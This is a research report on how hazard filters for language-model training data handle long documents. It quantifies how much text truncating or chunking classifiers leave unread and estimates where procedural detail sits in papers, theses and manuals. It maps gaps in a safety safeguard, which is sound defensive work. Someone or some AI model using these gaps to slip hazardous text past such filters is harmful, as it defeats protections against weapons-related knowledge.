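# Truncation and content position in the classification of long documents for hazardous content

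## What happens when a document is longer than its classifier can read?

Training-data filtering removes unwanted text from a corpus, the collection of documents used to train a language model. Developers have filtered out spam and toxic language for years. Some now also filter out hazardous knowledge, which is information that could help someone cause serious harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To find it among hundreds of millions of documents, they use classifiers, models that score a text for hazardous content. Many documents are longer than a classifier can read at once.

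Developers filter before training because removing knowledge afterwards works badly. A finished model can learn to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in its weights (the numbers that training sets), and further training can bring it back. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed weapons-related text from training data at the AI company Anthropic and trained new models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the margin over guessing. Scores on standard tests of general ability did not drop significantly.

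The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The British AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that retraining can often undo later protections with little computing, while undoing a stringent filter often takes far more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biothreat-related text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, but in their own protein models, about $80 of computing restored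 what filtering had removed.

### One score for a whole document

Most hazard filters keep or remove whole documents. Chen and colleagues scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for listed keywords, then ran a classifier on those with enough matches and used its score to decide which to keep.

These classifiers read text as tokens, units that average about four characters in English. Some are encoders, small models such as BERT and its successor ModernBERT that turn a text into a representation (a list of numbers), from which a final step computes a score. Others are language-model judges, general language models instructed to classify a document as hazardous or not. Judges can be more accurate, but they cost more. In a test on synthetic documents, the best judge that Chen and colleagues tried scored 0.96 on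 F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. They used the smaller model because running the judge over the entire corpus would have cost too much.

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 hazardous documents and a classifier flags 800 documents, of which 600 are hazardous. Its recall is 60%, because it missed 400 hazardous documents, and its precision is 75%, because it also flagged 200 harmless ones, such as chemistry textbooks.

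When a single score decides whether a long document stays in the training data, a mistaken "keep" leaves in every hazardous page, and even a correct "drop" may discard a hundred harmless pages along with two bad ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, object to document filtering because it has to remove much harmless text to catch the short hazardous passages within it. Documents that pass the filter can also contain unwanted passages. In experiments with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, *DETER* (2026) describes token filtering that removes medical passages from documents the document filter had kept.

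### Why the window has a limit

A model's window is the largest number of tokens it can read in one pass. For many BERT-era encoders, it is 512 tokens, roughly a page. Longformer, a later model built for long texts, takes 4,096, and some newer encoders take 8,192.

The limit comes largely from attention, the mechanism by which these models relate the words of a text to one another. *Automating Chapter-Level Classification for Electronic Theses and Dissertations* (Banerjee, Ingram and Fox, 2024) explains that attention weighs the relevance of each token across the entire sequence, however far apart the tokens are. In its full form, attention compares every token with every other, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n* × *n* comparisons. That is about 262,000 comparisons for 512 tokens and about 67 million for 8,192 tokens, or 256 times as many for a text sixteen times as long. Other parts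 of the model do work that grows only in proportion to length, so total computation rises more slowly than the square until texts get long. Training also contributes to the limit, since the original BERT learned a separate marker for each of 512 positions and has none for position 513.

Splitting a long document into chunks that the classifier scores separately reduces computation. Sixteen chunks of 512 tokens need about 4.2 million comparisons between tokens, a sixteenth of what a single pass over 8,192 tokens needs. However, the classifier never compares tokens from different chunks. Truncation takes less computation than chunking. It cuts the document to fit the classifier's window, usually by keeping only the opening.

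### Unread text and underweighted text

A classifier can fail on a long document in two different ways, which are easy to confuse because both give a hazardous document a low score.

When truncation cuts off a hazardous passage, the passage has no effect on the score, because the classifier reads only the text inside its window. More training examples or a better-chosen threshold will not change this. The filter catches such documents only when their openings indicate that they are hazardous.

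The other failure happens inside the window, when the classifier reads the passage but gives it too little weight. One cause is a position effect, in which detection changes only because of where the passage is in the input, so the same paragraph scores differently near the start than in the middle. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is in current long-window models. The other cause is dilution, in which the hazard signal weakens as more harmless text surrounds it.

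Dilution is easiest to see in a rule that Chen and colleagues tried alongside their trained classifiers. The rule scored a document by the density of listed hazardous names in it. Ten such names in a 1,000-word page make a density of 1%, but if that page is put in a report with 12,000 harmless words, the density falls below 0.1%. Encoders and judges that must represent a whole document at once are prone to a similar effect, although they do not explicitly divide by length. Human readers have noticed dilution in ordinary documents too. *Towards automatic extractive text summarization of A-133 Single Audit reports* (2019) records that general expository statements dominated the longer audit reports and "dilute" the relevant information, which was more concentrated in short and medium ones. Theses are another likely case, since their subject can change from chapter to chapter. Banerjee and colleagues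 give the example of an environmental science dissertation with chapters on statistics, policy and fieldwork, which a single label describes poorly.

A longer window avoids truncation, but it also surrounds a hazardous passage with more harmless text and allows the passage to appear in more positions. Splitting the document into chunks leaves less harmless text around the passage, but each chunk gets its own score, so there are more chances for a false alarm.

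### How long the documents are

Truncation is a moderate problem on the ordinary web. Pages in *ClueWeb22* (2022), a collection of ten billion web pages, average about 3,000 tokens of text, or 1,352 after menus and other surrounding content are removed. Even a 1,352-token page is too long for a 512-token window, but it fits easily into a window of several thousand tokens.

PDFs tend to be longer than web pages, and developers have begun to use them heavily. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of some three trillion tokens that the company built from PDFs after it had largely used up the web pages in Common Crawl, the public archive from which most open corpora come. Its median document is about 5,300 characters long, twice the figure for comparable corpora. The difference is much larger among the longest documents. One PDF in twenty exceeds about 68,000 characters, while the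 equivalent threshold in the web corpora is 11,000 to 13,000.

Many of these long files used to reach training corpora incomplete or not at all. Common Crawl stored only the first megabyte of any file until 2025, when it raised the cap to five megabytes. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, found that the old cap had truncated 23% of the PDFs in one crawl, and that those files held 63% of the text. Hugging Face recovered 137 million usable files from the original websites. This enriched the corpus, but it also meant that classifiers with fixed windows had to process the longest documents on the web.

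Most length figures for papers, theses and manuals are in pages, so they need converting to tokens. *DocPilot* (2026) gives both units for two test collections of long PDFs. One averages 47.5 pages and 21,214 tokens, or about 450 tokens a page, and the other averages 66 pages and 46,377 tokens, or about 700 a page. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) gives around 500 tokens for most pages of industrial technical reports.

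Most of the articles that *VL-DocIR* (2026) sampled from arXiv and PubMed have 10 to 15 pages, which suggests 4,500 to 10,500 tokens. *Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens directly in a scientific corpus and found a consistent average of 8,172 per paper, along with 84,396 per book. It counted them after removing reference lists and other clutter, which shrank the corpus by a fifth, so a paper taken straight from the web is probably closer to 10,000 tokens.

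**Theses.** Brailsford, Sowden and Figueira examined 800 doctoral theses from the University of Auckland in *Are doctoral theses changing over time?* and found a median length of around 200 pages. Science and engineering theses were shorter, moving towards 150 pages. These counts exclude reference lists and appendices, so the full files are longer. *Researcher determines average length of theses and dissertations in Quebec*, in University Affairs, reports an average of 251 pages for doctoral dissertations and 133 for master's theses in the province. Thesis pages tend to have wide spacing, but even at 450 tokens a page, 200 pages come to 90,000 tokens.

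**Manuals** vary most in length. *Question Answering over Electronic Devices* (2021) draws on 307,957 product manuals totaling about a billion words, or some 3,300 words (4,400 tokens) each. The 209 consumer-electronics manuals in *MPMQA* (2023) average 51 pages, many of them mostly pictures. Car manuals in *FETA* (2022) average 149 pages, perhaps 67,000 tokens. None of these collections consists of hazardous documents, so they only indicate how long documents of each kind tend to be.

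### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a document's tokens that the classifier reads. For a classifier that reads one window of *W* tokens from a document of *L* tokens,

coverage = min(1, *W*/*L*).

Coverage is 1 if the document fits in the classifier's window. For longer documents, coverage is inversely proportional to length, so doubling the length halves the coverage. Some filters also score a separate window at the end of the document, which in effect doubles *W*.

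Take the FinePDFs document at the 95th percentile. At four characters a token, 68,000 characters are about 17,000 tokens. A window of 512 tokens reads 3% of it, one of 2,048 reads 12%, and one of 8,192 reads 48%. The same sum for the other lengths gives:

| Document | Length in tokens | Window of 512 | Window of 2,048 | Window of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs, median | 1,325 | 39% | 100% | 100% |
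| Product manual, average | 4,400 | 12% | 47% | 100% |
| Scientific paper, average after cleaning | 8,172 | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| FinePDFs, 95th percentile | 17,000 | 3% | 12% | 48% |
| Car manual, average | 67,000 | 0.8% | 3% | 12% |
| Academic book, average after cleaning | 84,396 | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |
| Doctoral thesis, 200 pages | 90,000 | 0.6% | 2% | 9% |

The average cleaned paper only just fits the largest window, and an uncleaned one of 10,000 tokens would lose its last fifth.

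Coverage would equal recall only if each hazardous document contained a single short hazardous passage, equally likely to appear anywhere, and the classifier caught it whenever it fell inside the window. In real documents the subject appears early, which pushes recall above coverage, but the detail may come later, so the text the classifier reads can be a poor sample of the text that matters.

### Counting by documents and counting by tokens

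The share of a corpus that goes unread depends heavily on whether it is measured by document or by token. For example, a corpus might contain 95 documents of 1,000 tokens and five of 20,000. A classifier with a 2,048-token window would read 95 of the 100 documents in full, and average coverage per document would be 95.5%. But it would skip 17,952 tokens in each of the five long documents, for a total of 89,760, or 46% of the corpus's 195,000 tokens.

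In general, the unread share is the sum of max(0, *L* − *W*) over all documents, divided by the sum of *L*. Long documents have a large effect on this share because each holds more text and the classifier skips a larger part of it. For a hazard filter, the unread share should be counted in tokens, because the model trains on every token of a document that the filter keeps, including those the classifier skipped.

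Real corpora are about as lopsided as the invented one. *Grappling with the Scale of Born-Digital Government Publications* (2021) found that 72% of a sample of 1,000 government PDFs had five pages or fewer, while the 3% with 100 pages or more held over half of all the pages. Legal and government texts in *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) have a median length of 1,855 tokens but a mean of 6,237, and more than one in six exceeds 8,000 tokens. Among the 7.9 million PDFs that Foppiano studied, 5% are over 50 pages long, and these contain 53.5% of the text.

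Foppiano's totals also allow a rough lower bound on how much text a classifier would miss. The PDFs over 50 pages, which are one in twenty of the documents, average about 44,000 words. An 8,192-token window would cover less than a fifth of that, even if every word were a single token, which overstates the coverage. The unread text in these PDFs would make up at least 43% of all the text in the corpus.

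The academic web is even more extreme. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 122 million documents from German university websites. The median web page has 337 tokens and the median PDF has 1,292, but a quarter of the corpus's tokens, 78 billion, are in documents of at least 131,072 tokens. At most about 600,000 documents, half a percent of the total, are that long, and a classifier with an 8,192-token window reads at most about 6% of each.

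## Which parts of a long document do today's corpus filters read?

A filter's window and its reading rule both affect how much of a long document it misses. The reading rule determines which parts the classifier scores and how the filter combines several scores into one decision. Published rules range from scoring only the first page or so to scoring every word.

Several of these rules belong to quality filters, which select text that is likely to make a model more capable. Quality filters use the same kinds of encoder as hazard filters and process the same long documents, but they keep documents with high scores, while hazard filters remove them. If a quality filter skips a good chapter, the developer may lose some useful text, whereas if a hazard filter skips a hazardous chapter, the model may train on it.

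### The opening only

FineWeb-Edu is a quality-filtered corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of web pages more than ten times as large. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face built it. The company had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small encoder-based classifier to imitate those scores. Hugging Face ran the classifier over the whole collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

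The paper's description of the classifier gives no length limit. On the classifier's discussion page, divonysus asked in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier* how Hugging Face had handled longer pages, and a member of its team replied that the code truncates each page to the model's context length. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, which documents software for running the same classifier, lists a default limit of 512 tokens and no separate limit on characters. The company gives the same figure for a related model, *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*, which it built on the same encoder and used to create another large corpus, Nemotron-CC.

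In a complaint titled *Limitation*, a user gives a different figure, the first 1,500 characters, but neither the team's reply nor NVIDIA's code supports it. The user may have loosely converted the 512-token limit, which is about 2,000 characters at four characters a token. On either figure, the classifier reads fewer than 400 words. That is enough for the title and abstract of a scientific paper, so the rest of the paper is kept or removed based on its opening.

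This also affects research on hazard filters, because some of that research starts from FineWeb-Edu. *DETER* follows Rathi and Radford in training on FineWeb-Edu, so a quality filter that truncates its input had already selected the documents before any medical filter ran. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Hugging Face prompted Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages, which should have reduced the number of such pages. Yet in *The FineWeb Datasets*, models trained on FineWeb-Edu tended to predict academic text better than models trained on the unfiltered collection.

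### The opening and the end

Hugging Face's classifiers read more of each document in FinePDFs, its corpus of PDFs. They scored the first 2,048 tokens and, if the document was longer than 10,000 characters, the last 2,048 as well. The document got the higher of the two scores. The company used two classifiers, neither of which was meant to detect hazardous content. One removed spam, mainly keyword-stuffed previews presented as free books. The other picked the most educational tenth of the documents in each language for a separate corpus, *FinePDFs-Edu*.

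One FinePDFs document in twenty is longer than 17,000 tokens. In a document of that length, the classifier reads the first 2,048 tokens and the last 2,048, or 24% of the text, and skips the 12,904 in between. At 450 tokens a page, it reads about four and a half pages at each end of a 38-page document and skips the 29 pages in the middle. It reads only 6% of a 67,000-token car manual and under 5% of a 90,000-token thesis.

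Because of the cutoff at 10,000 characters, the classifier can also miss part of a document but read all of a slightly longer one. A document of 9,900 characters has about 2,475 tokens, and the classifier doesn't read the last 427. It reads all of a 10,100-character document, because the two windows overlap.

Reading the end of a long document as well doubles coverage but may not double the amount of useful text. In the scientific corpus described earlier, cleaning removed about a fifth of the text, including reference lists. For a 10,000-token paper, that is 2,000 tokens, almost exactly the size of the second window. If most of that material comes at the end, the second window is largely bibliography.

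Hugging Face could have set the limit higher than 2,048 tokens. For English, it used ModernBERT, which can read 8,192 tokens at once, or nearly half of the 17,000-token document. Speed is a likely reason for the shorter limit, since the company had to score an enormous number of files and reports a rate of over 220 samples a second on one processor.

The effect of taking the higher score also depends on what a high score means. The spam classifier gives spam a low score, so Hugging Face removes a long PDF only if both ends look like spam. In a hazard filter, where a high score means removal, the same rule would remove a document if either end looked hazardous. It would catch more hazardous documents than averaging the two scores, but the middle would still go unscored.

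### Every part, in pieces

Some quality filters read the whole document by classifying each piece separately. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) splits web pages into lines and classifies each one. *DataOrchestra* (2026) uses a language model to score chunks, and the model's instructions include a warning that a chunk may start or stop mid-sentence. Both filters read the middle of a document, but they lose context, so a line about quantities or temperatures can look harmless without the paragraph before it.

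The preferred kind of error also differs. *FinerWeb-10BT* favors keeping a poor line over discarding a good one, which is sensible when the worst result is some clutter in the corpus. A hazard filter usually needs to favor discarding harmless text over keeping hazardous text, and the developer has to set its threshold accordingly.

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must also combine the chunk scores into one. Suppose a classifier splits a 17,000-token document into 34 chunks of up to 512 tokens and scores each from 0 to 5. If one chunk gets a 5 and the rest get 0, the maximum is 5 and the average is about 0.15. Although the classifier has read every token, a filter that uses the average will almost certainly keep the document.

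In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran a filter on 600 billion tokens of training data to look for harm in a broad sense, including hate speech, violence, sexual content and illegal activity. The filter combines two scorers, one of which is an encoder fine-tuned on examples labeled for safety. When they compared classifiers, they split each text into chunks as long as the encoder's window and used the highest chunk score. They presumably did the same for the full corpus.

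The other scorer is a language-model judge, Qwen 2.5-7B. It is instructed to give the highest score that applies to any of the content, rather than a sum or an overall impression. When describing the judge, Maini and colleagues discuss the output format and the tendency of some judges to overrate danger, but give no rule for documents that exceed its context window. This omission matters less than it would in a filter with a single scorer, because the final score is the higher of the two, and a passage that the judge never read can still raise it through the encoder.

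*DETER* averages the numerical representations of all the chunks. Its filter targets medical documents as a harmless stand-in for hazardous ones, and averaging is reasonable for that purpose because a document about medicine is usually medical throughout. It would be a poor choice for finding two hazardous pages in a long report on something else, because the other pages would dilute their effect on the average.

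### A word search, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter to find what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological threats but harmless enough to study openly.

The researchers first built a list of terms from 15,231 papers that experts had already identified as containing proxy knowledge. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, went through each paper and extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to occur in general text, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, with general biology papers accounting for the rest. This left 6,178 terms.

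A program then searched every document from beginning to end. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stayed in the training data without further review. These made up 91.58% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining corpus. The other 8.42%, about 35 million documents, were candidates for the second stage.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. It splits any document longer than its 8,192-token window into chunks, scores each chunk between 0 and 1, and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. If the chunks fill the window, a 17,000-token document has three chunks and a 90,000-token thesis has eleven.

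A threshold of 0.0105 is so low that, taken at face value, a 1% probability of proxy knowledge in one chunk is enough to remove the document. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. They report that in the annealing data, the higher-quality text on which a model trains last, the word search caught 9.36% of documents and ModernBERT confirmed a little over half of them, 4.96% of the total. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02%.

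For both of the principal filtered models, the researchers filtered the 500 billion tokens of main pretraining data with the word search alone, removing every document with two or more listed terms. They used ModernBERT only on the annealing data of one of these models. In additional variants, they also used it on the pretraining data, where it made little difference to what the models learned. Across two tests of proxy knowledge, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%, and models trained with the four combinations of one-stage and two-stage filtering averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%.

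The second stage receives only documents that the word search has caught, and it either confirms them or returns them to the corpus. The chunk rule therefore reduces the number of harmless documents lost, while the word search sets the upper limit on recall. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the main filtering run did not use a large language model, and the whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

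### What a word search can and cannot see

A word search checks each word or phrase against a list without having to represent the document as a whole, so it has no window and never has to truncate a long PDF. A term on page 190 of a thesis counts as much as one on the title page. The computation grows in proportion to the document's length, and ordinary processors can do it.

The word search recognizes only the terms on its list. It does not take meaning into account, and a document with only one listed term gets through, however detailed the text around that term. The researchers' own test found a recall of 98%, but that figure applies mostly to documents like those the list came from. The test set consisted of papers from the same collection, rewritten versions of such papers, and web documents that Llama had labeled. The web documents came from those the word search had already caught,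 so they included none that it had missed.

Truncation can cause a filter to miss hazardous content in a long document, but a word search is more likely to flag a document the longer it is, because the rule requires two listed terms regardless of length. Suppose that harmless biology texts contain a listed term once in every 10,000 words on average, scattered at random. A 500-word page would have roughly a 0.1% chance of containing two or more, and a 60,000-word thesis would have a 98% chance. If the word search decides alone, nearly every such thesis is removed from the training data. The chunk classifier is most useful here because it can judge each part of the thesis by its content and return the harmless parts to the corpus.

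The rules differ most visibly on a long file. For a document of 17,000 tokens, they work out as follows:

| Filter | Looks for | What it reads | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Quality | First 512 tokens (3%) | One score |
| FinePDFs | Quality and spam | First and last 2,048 tokens (24%) | Higher of two scores |
| *FinerWeb-10BT* | Quality | Every line | Each line separately |
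| *DataOrchestra* | Quality | Every chunk | Each chunk separately |
| *DETER* | Medical text, as a stand-in for hazards | Every chunk | Average over chunks |
| Maini and colleagues, encoder | Harm in general | Every chunk | Highest chunk score |
| Maini and colleagues, judge | Harm in general | No rule given | Highest score that applies |
| O'Brien and colleagues, word search | Biothreat-related knowledge | Every word | Two or more listed terms |
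| O'Brien and colleagues, ModernBERT | Biothreat-related knowledge | Every chunk, if the word search caught the document | Any chunk above 0.0105 |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related knowledge | No rule given | One score per document |

### What Anthropic has disclosed

In their August 2025 report on Anthropic's experiments, Chen and colleagues describe six classification methods, the relative sizes of the models behind them and the threshold they chose. They do not give the classifier's context window or say whether it truncates longer documents or splits them, and if it splits them, how it combines the chunk scores. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much of a long document the filter reads, and the score for a 200-page thesis could be based on the first page or on all 200.

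In one experiment, Anthropic added its rule based on the density of hazardous names as a second filter that could flag documents on its own. The rule has no window, so adding it might have helped if the main classifier had been missing a lot of text beyond its own window. It brought no consistent improvement, but this does not settle how much of the long documents the classifier read, because dilution made the rule likely to miss the same ones that a truncating classifier would.

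## Where in papers, theses and manuals does hazardous detail sit?

A filter that skips part of a document loses any information that the part it reads doesn't contain. The opening usually reveals the topic but is less likely to contain operational detail, such as the materials, quantities, conditions and order of steps someone would need to carry out the work. The title of a sourdough paper shows that it is about bread, but the flour ratios, resting times and oven temperature a baker would need come later.

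A classifier that reads only the opening has to classify a document mainly by its topic. It may remove a history of a weapons program that would not help anyone build a weapon, and keep a document on an ordinary subject that has dangerous instructions on page 60.

No published study appears to have measured where hazardous passages occur within long documents. Researchers who build hazard filters have mostly labeled whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier on documents with one label each, and such labels don't record whether the hazard was in the abstract, the methods or an appendix. Any conclusion about position must therefore be inferred from studies of ordinary biomedical papers, from one case in which experts had to choose which parts of two papers to withhold, and from estimates based on the usual layout of theses and manuals.

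### What abstracts leave out

For years, researchers who used software to extract facts from biomedical papers worked mainly with abstracts, which were short and easy to obtain. Several teams then measured what information the abstracts left out.

Shah, Perez-Iratxeta and colleagues (2003), in *Information extraction from full text scientific articles*, compared the sections of 104 articles from the journal *Nature Genetics*. As keywords for each section, they chose nouns with strong links to many other nouns in the same sentences, then counted the keywords each pair of sections shared. Abstracts shared an average of 2.20 keywords with discussions, 2.01 with introductions and 1.77 with results, but only 0.92 with methods. In one article, on learning problems in mice, "mouse" was the only keyword in every section. The keywords unique to its methods section were about reagents and techniques.

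A larger study of 3,902 articles, *Distribution of information in biomedical abstracts and full-text publications* (Schuemie, Weeber and colleagues, 2004), found a similar pattern. Information density, measured in keywords per word, was highest in abstracts and lowest in methods and discussions, but the full texts contained almost twice as many biomedical concepts as the abstracts and nearly four times as many genes. Between 30% and 40% of the information in each section appeared in no other section, and the methods sections had the widest variety of chemicals and drugs.

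The low density of topical words in methods sections is not limited to *Nature Genetics* and medical journals. *Issues in learning an ontology from text* searched a corpus of research articles for animal-behavior terms and found them significantly rarer than average in methods and results, and more common in abstracts and bibliographies. This pattern could mislead a classifier that relies on topical words, because the pages with the most procedural detail may have relatively few of them.

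The gap between abstract and body also depends on the kind of information. Cohen, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text*, examined 97 articles on mouse genetics. Genes, the subject of the collection, appeared in 94 abstracts and all 97 bodies. Drugs appeared in fewer than 20 abstracts but in 85 bodies, and specific mutations in one abstract but nearly 20 bodies. The abstracts contained 11 data values in parentheses in total, and the bodies contained 2,116. Adjusted for length, the bodies had between seven and eight times as many.

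Zurrer, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in *STEED*, offer perhaps the clearest comparison of where papers state their topic and where they give procedural detail. They checked 320 papers, from three collections, on animal models of neurological disease. The species, disease and type of outcome appeared in 95% to 100% of abstracts. The sex of the animals, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know, appeared in at most 5% of abstracts, although 61% to 87% of papers, depending on the collection, gave it somewhere. *Towards classifying species in systems biology papers using text mining* cites earlier work that found reagents and laboratory kits were likewise rare in abstracts but common in methods sections.

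These studies count words and facts. Müller, Kenny and Sternberg (2004), in *Textpresso*, studied a task closer to a filter's, finding the documents that contain a given type of information. An expert recorded which of six types of data appeared in each of 965 articles on a species of worm, and the researchers tested whether a keyword search could find the right articles. Recall was about 45% when they searched abstracts and about 95% when they searched full texts. For some types, including data on antibodies, it rose from around 10% to 70%. But precision fell from 52% to 30%, because full texts often mention a keyword in passing. A hazard filter might likewise lose some precision if it reads more of each document.

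### Findings and procedures

Operational detail can also appear outside methods sections. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles*, traced facts about molecular interactions through 78 articles. Of the more specific facts, 74% appeared in a results section, 38% in an abstract and only 2% in a methods section. A dangerous finding is probably in a paper's results and may well be in its abstract too. The abstract is much less likely to contain a dangerous procedure.

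McIntosh and Curran also found that the later sections are hard to understand on their own. Only 35% of the specific facts could be fully recovered from a results section alone. This was less than half of the facts that appeared there, because understanding the rest required a synonym or a background fact from elsewhere. A classifier that reads the middle of a paper without its opening would have the same difficulty.

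The benefit of full text looks smaller when researchers pool many papers. In *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles*, Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues (2018) used software to look for known links between genes and diseases. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a true link above a false one (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was 0.91 for full texts and 0.85 for a standard collection of abstracts. For links between proteins, it was 0.73 and 0.70. They point out that the literature is highly redundant, so a link missing from one abstract may be in another.

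Redundancy helps someone who is collecting facts, but it makes filtering harder, because if ten papers contain the same procedure and the filter misses one of them, the procedure stays in the training data. Other papers' abstracts also contain only some of the detail that a paper's own abstract leaves out. *Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* found that only 7% of the molecular events described in the body of a paper also appeared in its abstract, and only 37% appeared in any abstract at all.

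### How far into a paper the methods begin

We can use the same studies to estimate how many tokens a classifier must process before it reaches a paper's methods. In the articles that Shah and colleagues analyzed, the average abstract had 52 nouns, the introduction 171, the methods 404, the results 600 and the discussion 331. If the sections come in that order, the methods begin 14% of the way through. In the animal-behavior corpus, which has longer introductions, they begin at 35%. In the average cleaned paper of 8,172 tokens, the methods would therefore start somewhere between 1,200 and 2,800 tokens in. A 512-token window would end well before that, and a 2,048-token window might include part of the methods or none.

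Some journals, including *Nature*, print the methods after the discussion. With the same section lengths, the methods would start between 66% and 74% of the way through, or at 5,400 to 6,100 tokens, so an 8,192-token window would still reach them. The end window that Hugging Face used for FinePDFs would cover most of the methods if nothing followed them, but it would often cover the reference list instead. The references would still indicate the topic, since the bibliographies in the animal-behavior corpus were especially rich in terms from the field, but they would contain no procedures.

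Other journals, such as *Science*, move much of the methods to a supplement, often in a separate file. In a training corpus, the supplement may be its own document or be missing. A supplement may have no abstract and start with procedures, so a classifier that reads only the opening would see more operational detail than usual and less context explaining what the procedures are for.

### What biosecurity advisers wanted to withhold

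In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished manuscripts on bird flu. In its first recommendations, quoted by Zimmer in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the experimental details and genetic data that would allow others to repeat the experiments. The board said in a statement reproduced by the National Academies that the conclusions should be published because the findings were important to public health and research. The US National Institutes of Health's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls the advice unprecedented.

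The board was willing to make public what the researchers had done and concluded, but it objected to releasing the operational information needed to repeat the work. Of that information, the experimental details belonged in the methods section and the genetic data in the results.

The advice changed within months. According to NIH, both research teams revised their manuscripts to clarify their results. The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. It unanimously recommended publishing one revised manuscript in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of the other after further scientific review (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). In a statement on the decision, NSABB (2012) said that additional information had changed its assessment of the risks and benefits, although publication still raised concerns about misuse. The US health secretary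 and NIH's director accepted the advice in April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers Says US Govt*.

The board's reversal weakens the case as evidence that these particular details were dangerous. It has less bearing on where such details sit, because the board changed its view on whether to publish them and did not suggest that the conclusions were the sensitive part. But this is a single case, and deciding what to print in a journal is different from deciding what to include in training data.

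Under the first recommendation, each paper could have kept much the same title and abstract without its sensitive details. A classifier that read only the title and abstract would have given the full and redacted versions almost the same score. It would probably have flagged both, which is good for recall, but it could not have told which version contained the details.

### Theses

A thesis usually has much more text before its methods than a paper does. A traditional thesis begins with front matter (a title page, abstract, acknowledgments and table of contents), followed by an introduction and a literature review. If the front matter took up 10 pages, the introduction 15 and the review 30, then at 450 tokens a page the methods chapter would start after 24,750 tokens, just beyond the end of a third 8,192-token window.

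Scaling up from papers gives a similar answer. If the methods begin 14% to 35% of the way through, as in the two sets of articles, they start 12,900 to 31,300 tokens into a 200-page thesis and 9,700 to 23,500 tokens into a 150-page science thesis. These figures are rough, because theses may divide their space differently from papers, but even the lowest is beyond the largest window of the filters described so far.

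Many science theses are collections of papers, with a separate methods section in each chapter. The first procedures come sooner than in a thesis with a single methods chapter, but the rest are scattered through the document. If a 90,000-token thesis has five chapters of equal length, the last one begins at 72,000 tokens, and a classifier that reads only the opening would miss any sensitive procedure in it. If that 18,000-token chapter were published as a separate paper, an 8,192-token window would cover almost half of it, probably including the start of the methods.

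A thesis's table of contents can partly compensate for truncation, because it comes within the first few pages and can reveal a sensitive chapter that the thesis title does not suggest. A 512-token window may end before the table of contents begins, but an 8,192-token window should usually include it. The table of contents helps more when chapter titles are specific, since a generic title such as "Materials and methods" does not show whether the chapter contains hazardous detail.

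Appendices come even later, and students often use them for full protocols, data tables and other material too detailed for the main text. The median of 200 pages excludes appendices, so an appendix to a thesis of that length would begin after about 90,000 tokens. An extra window at the end of the file might cover part of an appendix, or only part of the reference list.

### Manuals

Manuals consist largely of procedures, so the first one comes early. If the cover, contents and safety warnings take up five pages, the instructions begin about 2,250 tokens in. The warnings may cause a classifier to make errors, since they describe dangers in order to prevent them.

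However, the hazardous procedure is seldom the first one in a manual. A broad manual may contain hundreds of harmless procedures and one that a developer would want to remove. An 8,192-token window, which covers about an eighth of a car manual, would probably miss it. The opening would accurately describe the equipment or the field but give little sign of the hazardous procedure.

The estimates for the different kinds of document are as follows:

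| Document | Length in tokens | Procedures begin at |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, methods after introduction | 8,172 | 1,200–2,800 |
| Paper, methods last | 8,172 | 5,400–6,100 |
| Science thesis, 150 pages | 67,500 | 9,700–23,500 |
| Doctoral thesis, 200 pages | 90,000 | 12,900–31,300 |
| Car manual | 67,000 | 2,250, then throughout |

### When the opening is enough

A filter can remove a dangerous procedure based only on the document's opening if nearly every document on a certain topic is hazardous and nearly every hazardous document states that topic at the start.

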